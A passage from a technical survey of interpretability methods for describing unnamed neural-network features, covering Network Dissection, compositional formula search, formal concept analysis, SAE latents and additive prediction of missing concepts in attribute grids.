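The model can then use the word in instructions. In a follow-up study the same year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also asked models to define their new words. To check a definition, they substituted it for the word in a prompt and measured whether it had the same effect on the model's output. Some definitions contained words that a human reader would think unrelated to the concept but that affected the model similarly.

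The concepts in these experiments included flattery, incorrect answers and reply length, which all have English names. That made the results easy to check, but they don't show how well the method works on a concept that people cannot describe. The texts that most strongly activate an unlabelled latent could serve as training examples for a new word that refers to it. If the latent has no coherent meaning, the model may still produce a fluent definition, and the substitution test would then be the main safeguard against accepting that definition.

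## Describing unnamed features by combining known terms

Most of the clusters that matched no single linguistic category were combinations of a few categories. A researcher can therefore describe more features with a fixed vocabulary by joining its terms with AND, OR and NOT and searching for the formula that best fits each feature. The search is difficult because the number of possible formulas is enormous. The results are also hard to interpret, because a formula can fit a feature without capturing what the feature's cases have in common.

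### One label per neuron

The approach grew out of a method that gives each neuron the single term that fits it best. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to networks that classify photographs. In these networks, a neuron has a separate activation for each region of the image, so its activations form a coarse map. The terms came from Broden, a collection of images labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

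For each neuron k, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of locations. They enlarged the neuron's map to the size of the image and marked the region M where the activation was above the threshold. They then compared M with the region L that carries the label for a concept c, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

Both areas are totals over the whole dataset. The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and its label is the one with that score.

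A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since two equally large regions meet it when only about 8% of each lies inside the other. But the 0.5% threshold keeps scores low. A concept that covers 5% of the area can't score above 0.1, even if the neuron never fires outside it. IoU is therefore more useful for comparing labels than for judging how good a single label is.

Bau and colleagues asked people to rate the labels for neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the top convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the lowest layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden has too few terms for simple patterns. For example, the automatic label for one neuron was "crosswalk", while a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score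 badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden.

They also checked whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They applied a random rotation to the activations of 256 neurons, which mixes the neurons together without losing information. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%, so these neurons line up with Broden's concepts much better than random directions do.

### Searching for a formula

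Suppose a neuron fires at places 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a set of images and nowhere else. The label "water" applies at places 1, 2 and 5, "blue" at 3, 4 and 6, and "boat" at 5 and 6. None of the three labels applies outside these six places.

| Formula | Places it covers | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| water | 1, 2, 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| blue | 3, 4, 6 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| water OR blue | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
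| (water OR blue) AND NOT boat | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

It is easy to try every formula in this example, but with 1,200 terms there are more than 15 billion ways to build a formula of up to three terms. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore used beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates. The search first scores each term on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every term in the vocabulary, using AND, OR and AND NOT, scores the results and again keeps the ten best. This repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. In the example, the search would start with "water" or "blue", reach "water OR blue" in the next round and add "AND NOT boat" in the round after that.

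Mu and Andreas applied this method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise types of scene. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single terms, which is equivalent to Network Dissection, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas added little. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-term formula, which included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields and railings, had an IoU of 0.17. The neuron responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest term in the list.

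Longer formulas also distinguished neurons that had shared a label. Fifteen neurons had been labelled "pool table", and only 42% of the single-term labels belonged to just one neuron, compared with 97% of the three-term formulas. This may mean that the neurons are specialised, but with billions of formulas available, most neurons would probably get a unique formula anyway.

### A concept or a list of cases?

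It isn't clear whether "(water OR blue) AND NOT boat" describes a single concept. The neuron fires at two places with water that isn't blue and at two blue places without water. It might be responding to one property, such as a smooth open surface, which lakes and clear skies share and boats interrupt, or it might equally be responding to two unrelated things. The IoU is 1.0 either way. Formulas using these three terms can perfectly fit 16 of the 64 possible subsets of the six places, so a perfect score could be a coincidence.

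Mu and Andreas read the formulas for a random sample of 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas whose terms were clearly related, such as several kinds of tower. Another 10 had learned a narrower version of a known concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The remaining 28 are the most relevant to unnamed features, because their terms had no obvious connection. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula doesn't define vertical rails, since a detector of vertical rails should fire on a picture of a barred prison window, but according to the formula this neuron should not. A person can still use the formula's terms as clues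 to guess the missing term, then test the guess on new pictures.

Changing the input is another way to test a formula. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the network's recognition of swimming holes. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, this network and several others classified the picture as a grotto. The words "AND NOT blue" therefore correspond to something that affects the network's output. Another neuron responded to both clean rooms and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's classification to "clean room". The same edit did not work on the other networks. These are selected examples and don't show how often a formula predicts such effects.

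They repeated the study on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using the words and parts of speech in each sentence as the vocabulary. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence. Given a sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When the second sentence was changed to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network answered that the two sentences contradict each other. The better a formula fitted a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, better fits went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.31). A simple formula that fits a neuron well may therefore reveal a learned shortcut rather than a sophisticated concept.

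### Does beam search find the best formula?

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula under the same rules. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper and a lower bound on the IoU that the formula could reach with more terms. It discards any formula whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound found so far.

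The bounds take little computation because many pixels carry only one label. On those pixels, joining two different terms with OR adds their areas, joining them with AND leaves nothing, and AND NOT leaves the first term unchanged. Only the pixels with several labels require estimates. With Broden's vocabulary, the algorithm estimated scores for about 100 million candidates per neuron but calculated the exact IoU for only 47 on average. It took about an hour and a half per neuron, about as long as the original beam search.

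When concepts overlapped, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, but the losses in score were small. Among the ResNet neurons for which the two methods disagreed, the better formulas raised the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077. However, in at least 73% of the disagreements in each network, the better formula contained different concepts. Two formulas can therefore fit almost equally well but suggest different meanings, so a gain of 0.004 is a weak reason to prefer one over the other.

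In some cases the scores were identical and only the grouping differed. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such picture. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which leaves out this untested exception.

A formula for the strongest 0.5% of activations also leaves most of a neuron's behaviour undescribed. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a neuron's activations into several ranges, from weak to strong, and find a formula for each. They warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, and recommend reporting other measures beside it. Two of these are

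activation coverage = |M ∩ L| / |M|,

detection accuracy = |M ∩ L| / |L|.

Activation coverage is low if the neuron often fires where the formula doesn't apply, and detection accuracy is low if the formula often applies where the neuron doesn't fire. In the example, "water" has an activation coverage of 2/4 and a detection accuracy of 2/3.

### Adding terms to the vocabulary

Combining terms becomes inefficient when a feature is more general than the vocabulary. To describe a neuron for animals, a formula would need a separate term for every kind of animal in the images. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided this by linking Broden's labels to WordNet, which records that cats and dogs are both animals. The region for a general term is the union of the regions for everything below it:

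L(animal) = L(cat) ∪ L(dog) ∪ …

Adding more general terms from WordNet turned 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts without any new annotation. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched a neuron by IoU were among those added from WordNet. Many neurons that seemed to have no good label therefore matched concepts that were more general than Broden's terms but already had names.

Massidda and Bacciu also ranked concepts by the share of a concept's area on which the neuron fires, which is the same quantity as detection accuracy. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top concepts by IoU were "house", "shelter" and "building". The top concepts by the other measure were "bandstand", "pavilion", "shed", "greenhouse" and "circus tent". The second list suggests a narrower category of free-standing structures for which English has no everyday word. It doesn't establish that the neuron detects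 this category, because the measure ignores the neuron's responses outside each concept.

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the researcher choose the vocabulary by typing a list of concepts. A segmentation model marks where each concept appears in the images, and then the usual search for formulas begins. For a network trained on scenes, formulas based on these automatic markings fitted about as well as formulas based on human ones. The average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079 with automatic markings and 0.070 with human ones.

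The advantage was larger for a network that classifies bird species, for which no suitable annotations existed. Earlier methods would have had to test it on annotated street and indoor scenes. When La Rosa and Gilpin did this, the best-fitting labels for its neurons included "pool table" and "car", although the network had learned only from pictures of birds. A hundred participants rated the relevance of the labels from 1 to 5, giving formulas from a bird vocabulary an average of 4.30, compared with 1.51 for the scene vocabulary.

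A researcher can also correct the vocabulary after seeing the results. One neuron in the scene network had the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The images suggested it was responding to shop windows, which weren't in the vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing terms, and the search found a formula with a higher score. If a researcher suggests a term that fits worse than the existing ones, the search doesn't use it. The method still depends on somebody noticing the missing concept and on a segmentation model that can detect it. La Rosa and Gilpin report that these models still have difficulty with visual patterns.

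### Deriving every concept from a table

The methods so far start with a neuron and look for a description. Formal concept analysis starts with a table of objects and attributes and derives every concept that the table supports, whether or not anyone has a name for it. *Assessing Semantic Annotation Activities with Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) traces the theory to work by Rudolf Wille in 1982. Here is a table for four animals:

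| | flies | feathers | lives in water | lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat | × | | | |
| sparrow | × | × | | × |
| penguin | | × | × | × |
| trout | | | × | × |

For a set of objects A, let A′ be the set of attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes B, let B′ be the set of objects that have all of them. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept if

A′ = B and B′ = A.

The set A contains every object that has all the attributes in B, and B contains every attribute that all the objects in A share. A is the extent of the concept and B is its intent.

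To find a concept, we can start with any object, such as the trout, which lives in water and lays eggs. The animals that do both are the penguin and the trout, which share no other attributes. So {penguin, trout} with {lives in water, lays eggs} is a formal concept, although everyday English has no word for egg-laying animals that live in water.

Doing this for every starting set gives eight concepts, whose extents are all four animals, the egg-layers {sparrow, penguin, trout}, the fliers {bat, sparrow}, the birds {sparrow, penguin}, the unnamed set {penguin, trout}, the sparrow alone, the penguin alone and the empty set. The bat alone is not an extent, because its only attribute is flying and the sparrow also flies.

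The concepts form a lattice, which means any two have a largest concept contained in both and a smallest concept containing both. For example, the largest concept contained in both the birds and {penguin, trout} is {penguin}, and the smallest concept containing both is the egg-layers.

Formal concept analysis joins attributes only with AND, which partly solves the problem of lists. With OR and NOT, a formula could pick out any of the 16 possible sets of animals. For example, "(flies OR lives in water) AND NOT feathers" describes the bat and the trout, which have none of the table's attributes in common. Formal concept analysis never produces that set, because a concept's members must share every attribute in its intent. But using only AND also prevents it from arriving at vertical rails from labels for cradles, buses and fire escapes. It can also produce too many concepts to examine, since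 a table with 20 attributes may yield over a million.

### Attribute exploration

A table can also suggest false rules. In the table above, every animal that lives in water lays eggs. *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024) gives a similar rule from a table of planets, in which every large planet is far from the sun and has a moon. That rule fails for planets in general, because astronomers have found giant planets very close to their stars.

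Attribute exploration is a procedure for checking such rules. A program finds a rule that holds in the table, and an expert judges whether it holds in general. The program records the rule if it does; otherwise, the expert supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. For the rule about water and eggs, the expert might supply the dolphin, which lives in water but doesn't lay eggs. The table then contains a new concept, {penguin, trout, dolphin}, whose only shared attribute is living in water. The concept {penguin, trout} remains, but living in water is no longer enough to define it.

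The program continues until no open questions remain. According to *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026), if the expert is reliable and the list of attributes is finite and fixed, the result is a complete set of rules with no redundancy. For example, a researcher could apply the procedure to a network by asking whether every text that activates latents A and B also activates latent C, and then searching for a text that breaks the rule. The studies of language models described below build lattices but don't use this procedure.

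### Lattices from language models

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, built tables of this kind from BERT, which learned during training to fill in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "The ___ is an animal that can swim" and recorded the probability p that it assigned to each animal. After combining the results from three different wordings, they rescaled the probabilities:

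r = (log p − min log p) / (max log p − min log p),

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the whole table. An animal has the attribute if r exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Formal concept analysis then turns the table into a lattice.

The quality of the tables varied widely. The basic version of BERT ranked a correct answer first in about 75% of cases for regions and their official languages, but in less than 8% for animals and 25 kinds of behaviour. In the animal table, a correct answer was still among the first ten about half the time. BERT did poorly on diseases and symptoms, but versions trained on biomedical texts did much better.

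The lattice for languages contained a concept of regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Xiong and Staab call this a latent concept because nobody had defined it beforehand. They also mention birds that swim and hunt, which have no common term. But any accurate table of official languages would yield the same German-and-French concept. The result shows that BERT has learned which languages people speak in these regions, but not that it has an internal feature for speaking both, because Xiong and Staab built the table from the model's predictions, not its activations.

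Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, works with activations. He gives each attribute a direction b and a threshold t, and an object with activations f has the attribute if

b · f ≥ t.

The objects that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a concept with several attributes is the region where all the conditions hold. Xiong finds b by taking the difference between the average activations of objects with and without the attribute, then adjusting it for how much the activations vary within each group. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average positions along b.

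He tested three language models on concepts from WordNet. F1 scores were 78% to 83% for the attributes of animals, plants and food, and 70% to 75% for events and mental concepts. Random directions scored at most about 50%. Another language model, GPT-4o, chose the attributes and produced the comparison labels, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

Xiong proves that this construction always yields a lattice, but so does any table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random, so the proof is not evidence about the models. The evidence is how well the directions predict attributes and how well the lattice predicts which concepts fall under which, where the best F1 was 77%. His examples of combined concepts are less convincing. For the overlap of "horse" and "zebra", the method's top suggestions included "pony", "stallion" and "foal". A pony is not a kind of zebra,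 so these look more like words related to horses than a true intersection.

### Combining latents instead of words

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, took the attributes from the network itself. They treated each token as an object and each SAE latent as an attribute of the tokens that activate it. They used about 169,000 tokens to analyse 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Latents don't need names to serve as attributes, so the resulting concepts are not restricted to human vocabulary.

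Their main question was how well human concepts match the sets of inputs that latents pick out, alone or together. To study this, they partly looked at sets of tokens that activate two latents at once. These sets rarely matched the set for any single latent, but a rule described 31% of them well (with an F1 above 0.7). Some were straightforward combinations, while others had a meaning that neither latent suggested alone. For example, one latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for sorting. Together they picked out "add", "insert" and "delete" (with an F1 of 0.94), which a programmer might call editing operations. Other intersections had no apparent meaning, even though their latents were often active together.

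When Zhang and colleagues instead took the tokens that activate one latent but not another, a rule fitted only 1% to 4% of the sets. Geometry offers an explanation. In a simple SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are all active is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Zhang and colleagues prove that AND can separate a concept C from the rest of the data, given suitable latents, exactly when

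Conv(C) ∩ closure(X ∖ C) = ∅,

where X is all the data and Conv(C) is the smallest convex region around C. The closure adds boundary points to the set of non-members. The condition can fail for a category such as "mammals other than cats" if the activations for cats lie in the middle of those for other mammals.

Latents seldom matched human concepts. The researchers looked for latents that represent the first letter of a word, and found a good match for only 5% of SAE-letter pairs. The closest latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so its category was closer to "b near the start". No single latent represented a capital letter after a space, a conjunction that is simple for people, but an intersection of two latents expressed it in 36% of cases.

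### The limit of combinations

No combination of labels can distinguish between two inputs with identical labels. In the example with six places, places 1 and 2 both have only the label "water". If the neuron fired at place 1 but not at place 2, every formula, however long, would get one of them wrong. Similarly, in formal concept analysis, if we add a salmon with the same attributes as the trout, no concept will contain one fish without the other. Attribute exploration doesn't help, because its classical form adds objects but keeps the attributes fixed.

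These methods can therefore describe a feature only by combining terms already in the scheme. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that a feature missing from the annotated data can't appear in an explanation. A poorly fitting formula can still help a person think of the missing term, as it did with vertical rails and shop windows.

A poor fit doesn't prove that a term is missing. Mu and Andreas suggest that noise and errors by the neuron could also account for behaviour that their formulas leave unexplained. To test this, a researcher could collect many pairs of inputs that have the same labels but very different activations. If the inputs with high activations share some visible property, that property is a candidate for a new term. If they share nothing recognisable, the cause could equally be noise or a feature the existing terms don't cover.

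## Predicting a feature from an empty cell in a grid of attributes

A researcher can use a grid of attributes to calculate where in activation space a concept should lie before finding it, whereas a formula built from known terms describes a feature already located. Such a prediction is the closest equivalent in neural networks to Mendeleev's predictions of undiscovered elements from his periodic table. The calculation works only if the effects of the attributes are additive.

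### The missing elder brother

A table of kinship words in *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) marks "elder brother" as a gap in English, although Japanese, Indonesian (*abang*) and Javanese (*kangmas*) have a word for it. Whether this is a gap depends on the definition. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts any concept without a single-word equivalent as a gap, even if speakers can express it by combining words. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) treats "elder brother" as a stable combination of words, which could fill the gap under a definition that accepts such combinations.

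English also has no single words for younger brothers, elder sisters or younger sisters. To place the four kinds of sibling in activation space, a researcher could average a network's activations over sentences about each. Suppose that this gives the following vectors for three of them, with invented numbers in two dimensions:

| | younger | elder |
|---|---|---|
| brother | (1, −1) | ? |
| sister | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

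Let v(a, b) be the vector for value a of one attribute and value b of the other. If moving from b′ to b shifts the activations equally for a and a′, then v(a, b) − v(a, b′) = v(a′, b) − v(a′, b′), and so

v(a, b) = v(a, b′) + v(a′, b) − v(a′, b′).

The four vectors are then the corners of a parallelogram, and any three of them determine the fourth. For elder brothers, the prediction is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1).

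The researcher now collects sentences about elder brothers and measures (0.8, 1.1). This differs from the prediction by (−0.2, 0.1), which has a length of 0.22. That is about 16% of the length of the predicted vector, 1.41.

Percentages of this kind can mislead because vectors with a large component in common always look similar. If (10, 10) were added to every vector in the grid, the error would still be 0.22, but it would be only 1.4% of the predicted length. Comparing the error with the distances between cells, or with the error after shuffling the labels, is more informative.

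### The interaction term

The part of a cell that addition can't account for is called the interaction term. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, define it by splitting each cell of a grid into four parts:

v(a, b) = μ + α(a) + β(b) + γ(a, b).

Here μ is the average of all cells, α(a) is the average of row a minus μ, β(b) is the average of column b minus μ, and γ(a, b) is whatever remains. In the sibling grid with the measured vector filled in, the additive parts for elder brothers sum to (0.85, 1.075), so the interaction term γ is (−0.05, 0.025).

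This is smaller than the error of (−0.2, 0.1) because the prediction from three cells also picks up their interaction terms. In general, the measured vector minus the prediction is

γ(a, b) − γ(a, b′) − γ(a′, b) + γ(a′, b′).

In a two-by-two grid, that is always four times γ(a, b). In a larger grid, a researcher can fit the additive parts to all the filled cells at once, which makes the prediction less sensitive to any one cell. Either way, the prediction is accurate only to the extent that the interaction terms are small.

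Kinship words show how attributes can interact. According to *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Northern Sami has separate words for a father's elder brother (*eahki*) and a father's younger brother (*čeahci*), but only one for a mother's brother (*eanu*). If a network represented uncles this way, relative age would shift its activations on the father's side but not on the mother's. No sum of a "father's side" vector and an "elder" vector could reproduce that. For three attributes, *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits activations into a mean, an additive term for each attribute, an interaction term for each pair, and one for all three together.

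An apparent interaction can also come from badly matched examples. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how language models describe invented people, gives the example of a cell that happens to contain more poor people than the others. An analysis of only the cell's two attributes would mistake the effect of poverty for an interaction. Likewise, if most of the sentences about elder brothers came from fairy tales, the measured vector would partly represent fairy tales. The audit's remedy is to include all known attributes in the additive model.

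A small interaction gives little reason to think that a cell has a feature of its own. If the additive prediction for elder brothers were exact, the network would need only its features for "elder" and "brother" to represent them. A separate feature for elder brothers would add its own direction to the sum, and this would show up as an interaction. Researchers can therefore use the additive prediction to decide where to look, but a consistent departure from it is better evidence of a dedicated feature.

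That evidence is inconclusive, because networks can create interactions themselves. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of words and word classes added together without interacting. Networks with ReLU units still had a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, against about 5% expected by chance. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, however. Linear networks can't produce an interaction from additive inputs.

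### Analogies between words

Researchers first used this arithmetic on word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words near it in a large collection of text. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This is the sibling calculation applied to a grid of rank and sex.

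On the benchmark that Mikolov's group published, one well-known method, GloVe, later answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that more than half of the benchmark's questions about meaning concerned capitals and their countries. They built a more balanced test with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. GloVe's accuracy was 80.4% on the old test and 28.5% on the new one. The results for a second model, built by counting which words occur together, show how much depends on the relation:

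| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| capital and country | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| regular plural | student, students | 71% |
| comparative | strong, stronger | 61% |
| binary opposites | up, down | 33% |
| male and female | actor, actress | 25% |
| animal and its young | cat, kitten | 2% |
| adding "-less" | life, lifeless | 0% |
| animal and its shelter | fox, den | 0% |

Sex is one of the attributes in the sibling grid, so 25% is discouraging. The low scores for young animals are also surprising, since "young" looks like an ordinary attribute that should combine with any species. These models are old, but success with one relation is still little evidence of success with the next.

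Even the high scores may overstate the method's success, because the standard test removes the three words in the question from the possible answers. A prediction that lands nearest to "king" therefore counts as correct if "queen" is the next nearest word. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that the shifts between correctly paired words were more alike than the shifts between shuffled pairs, but only slightly for relations that depend on meaning or factual knowledge. Some of the success on factual relations, such as capitals, is probably an artefact. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the shift from almost any capital to almost any country will point in roughly the same direction.

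An empty cell has no word to retrieve. The word nearest to the prediction for elder brothers might be "brother", which would not show whether the prediction had succeeded. A test of the method therefore has to compare the predicted vector with a measured one.

### Why attributes might add

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the parallelograms from the statistics of text. They assume that a word is a list of d attributes, each with two values, such as royal or not royal. They also assume that each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. If P(i) is the probability of word i and P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, then

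P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) = F₁(i, j) × F₂(i, j) × … × F_d(i, j),

where the factor F_k depends only on the values that the two words have for attribute k. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] = log F₁(i, j) + log F₂(i, j) + … + log F_d(i, j).

Changing one attribute of word i, for instance from male to female, changes only one term of the sum, and the size of the change doesn't depend on whether the word is royal. The difference between "king" and "queen" is therefore the same as the difference between "man" and "woman" for every neighbouring word j, so embeddings built from these logarithms have exact parallelograms. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) had already given conditions under which analogies are linear, without strong assumptions about how words are distributed. Korchinski and colleagues add an account of where the regularity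 could come from.

The independence assumption could fail for siblings. Suppose that being male multiplies a sibling's rate of appearing near the word "heir" by 3, and being the elder multiplies it by 2. If the effects were independent, the factor for elder brothers would be 6. In texts about families where the eldest son inherits, the true factor might be 20. The excess, log(20/6), or about 1.2, is an interaction. It exists because elder brothers had a social role that neither attribute explains.

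The most relevant result for empty cells comes from Korchinski and colleagues, who studied word analogies when most possible words are missing. With 12 binary attributes there are 4,096 possible words, and no language has a word for every combination. They kept a random 15% of them, about 600 words, and added noise to the co-occurrence rates. Analogies among the remaining words still worked very well, because the attribute directions stay almost unchanged as long as there are many more words than attributes. A mostly empty grid is therefore not an obstacle in itself. But they removed words at random. A real language may lack a word for reasons related to the concept, and then the filled cells could be a poor guide to the empty one. They also note that their model doesn't cover words with several meanings or attributes arranged in a hierarchy.

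A similar condition holds for CLIP, which places images and texts in one space. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that the text vectors for a grid of captions are sums of attribute vectors if and only if the attributes are independent given any image. A picture of a red car outside a blue house breaks this condition because the right colour for a caption depends on which object the caption mentions.

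Their example of an interaction is "green house". When they gave an image generator the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green". They then replaced the prompt's vector with the sum of the average vector, a "green" vector and a "house" vector, the last two calculated by averaging over many captions. This made the generator produce houses that were green in colour. Anyone predicting the cell "green house" by addition would therefore get a house painted green and miss the more interesting concept, a glass building for plants.

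Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from what a network can do rather than the data it learned from. They consider linear probes trained on some combinations of two-valued attributes. They prove that, under standard training, if the probes recognise every attribute correctly in all the other combinations, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from, then the activations must be sums of one vector per attribute value, and the shifts from changing different attributes must be perpendicular. The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, and they call it an idealisation. Real networks needn't meet it, so the theorem gives a reason to expect some additivity but doesn't guarantee it.

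### How well addition works in current networks

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, come closest to testing the method on empty cells. They left out one combination of attributes, estimated a vector for each attribute from the remaining combinations, and added the vectors for the missing combination's attributes to predict its vector. They did this for every combination, then repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the predicted and measured vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

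| Vectors | Cosine similarity | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT, sentences | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Llama, sentences | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| BERT before training, sentences | 0.988 | 0.988 |

SBERT is a version of BERT adapted to produce one vector per sentence, and Llama is a language model from Meta. The sentences were requests to a digital assistant, labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre". For SBERT, the correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time, compared with 4% for shuffled labels. The shuffled comparison matters because the untrained BERT's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, which makes any prediction look accurate.

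The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' conclusion that additivity drops sharply in SBERT's last layer, where the similarity falls from 0.94 to 0.78. The similarity for shuffled labels falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the correct labels grows. The share of correct combinations among the nearest five hardly changes. The drop probably has more to do with how spread out the vectors are than with additivity.

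Results on other data varied widely. For users of a film-rating website, arranged in a grid of two sexes and seven age groups, the similarity was 0.97 and the prediction was nearest to the correct cell 94% of the time. Each cell averages over hundreds of people, which removes much of the individual variation. For words made of a root and several suffixes, such as "weightily", the similarity was only 0.44 in an older word embedding. This was higher than with shuffled labels but too low to locate a word reliably.

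Adjectives and nouns are an easier case. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compares the vector for "red ball" with the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball". In embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum was almost as close to "red ball" as the paraphrase "red-colored ball" was.

Houghton and colleagues measured the interaction term directly in six language models. They took English words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's activations separately for each use. In the final layer, the interaction accounted for 10% to 24% of the variation among these averages. In a similar grid of nouns used as subjects and objects, it accounted for 5% to 9%. In both grids, the interaction was close to zero at the input and grew through the layers.

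An additive model captures 76% to 90% of the variation, but most of that comes from knowing which word it is. The shift from noun to verb that all words share accounted for only 4% to 8%, less than the interaction in every model. Addition would therefore miss more of the change from "walk" the noun to "walk" the verb than it captured. The interaction was also systematic. After Houghton and colleagues removed each word's own component and the shared shift from the activations of the largest models, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with at least 90% accuracy.

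The fit is looser in networks for images. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, a similar network called SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. One of their datasets consists of simple shapes that vary in six attributes, including size, colour and position. They measured the fit of the additive model with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

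Across datasets, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Addition leaves roughly half the variation unexplained, even within the part of the activations that the attribute probes use. Networks with a higher R² recognised attributes more accurately in combinations that the probes hadn't seen during training. This agrees with the theorem, but the correlation alone doesn't show that additivity causes the better performance.

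A poor fit in the activations may still be good enough for some purposes. Trager and colleagues used additive vectors to label photographs with one of 28,175 attribute-object pairs. They needed only 360 vectors and chose the correct pair 11.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% when they used a separate vector for every pair. On a dataset of shoes, the separate vectors did slightly better. But these tests don't involve empty cells, because the additive vectors were averages over all the pairs, including the one to be predicted.

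### Parallelograms among SAE latents

If SAE latents formed parallelograms, a researcher could find three latents at the corners of one and search the dictionary for the fourth. A corner without a latent would be a gap. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such structures in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated the difference between every pair of latent directions and grouped similar differences, since two pairs with the same difference form a parallelogram. They also looked for trapezoids, in which the two differences are parallel but have different lengths.

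Li and colleagues report in their abstract that the latents contain parallelograms and trapezoids, but they write in the detailed account that their search among the latents found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's activations in an early layer for words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. The activations didn't form good parallelograms either, and the direction with the most variation mainly represented word length.

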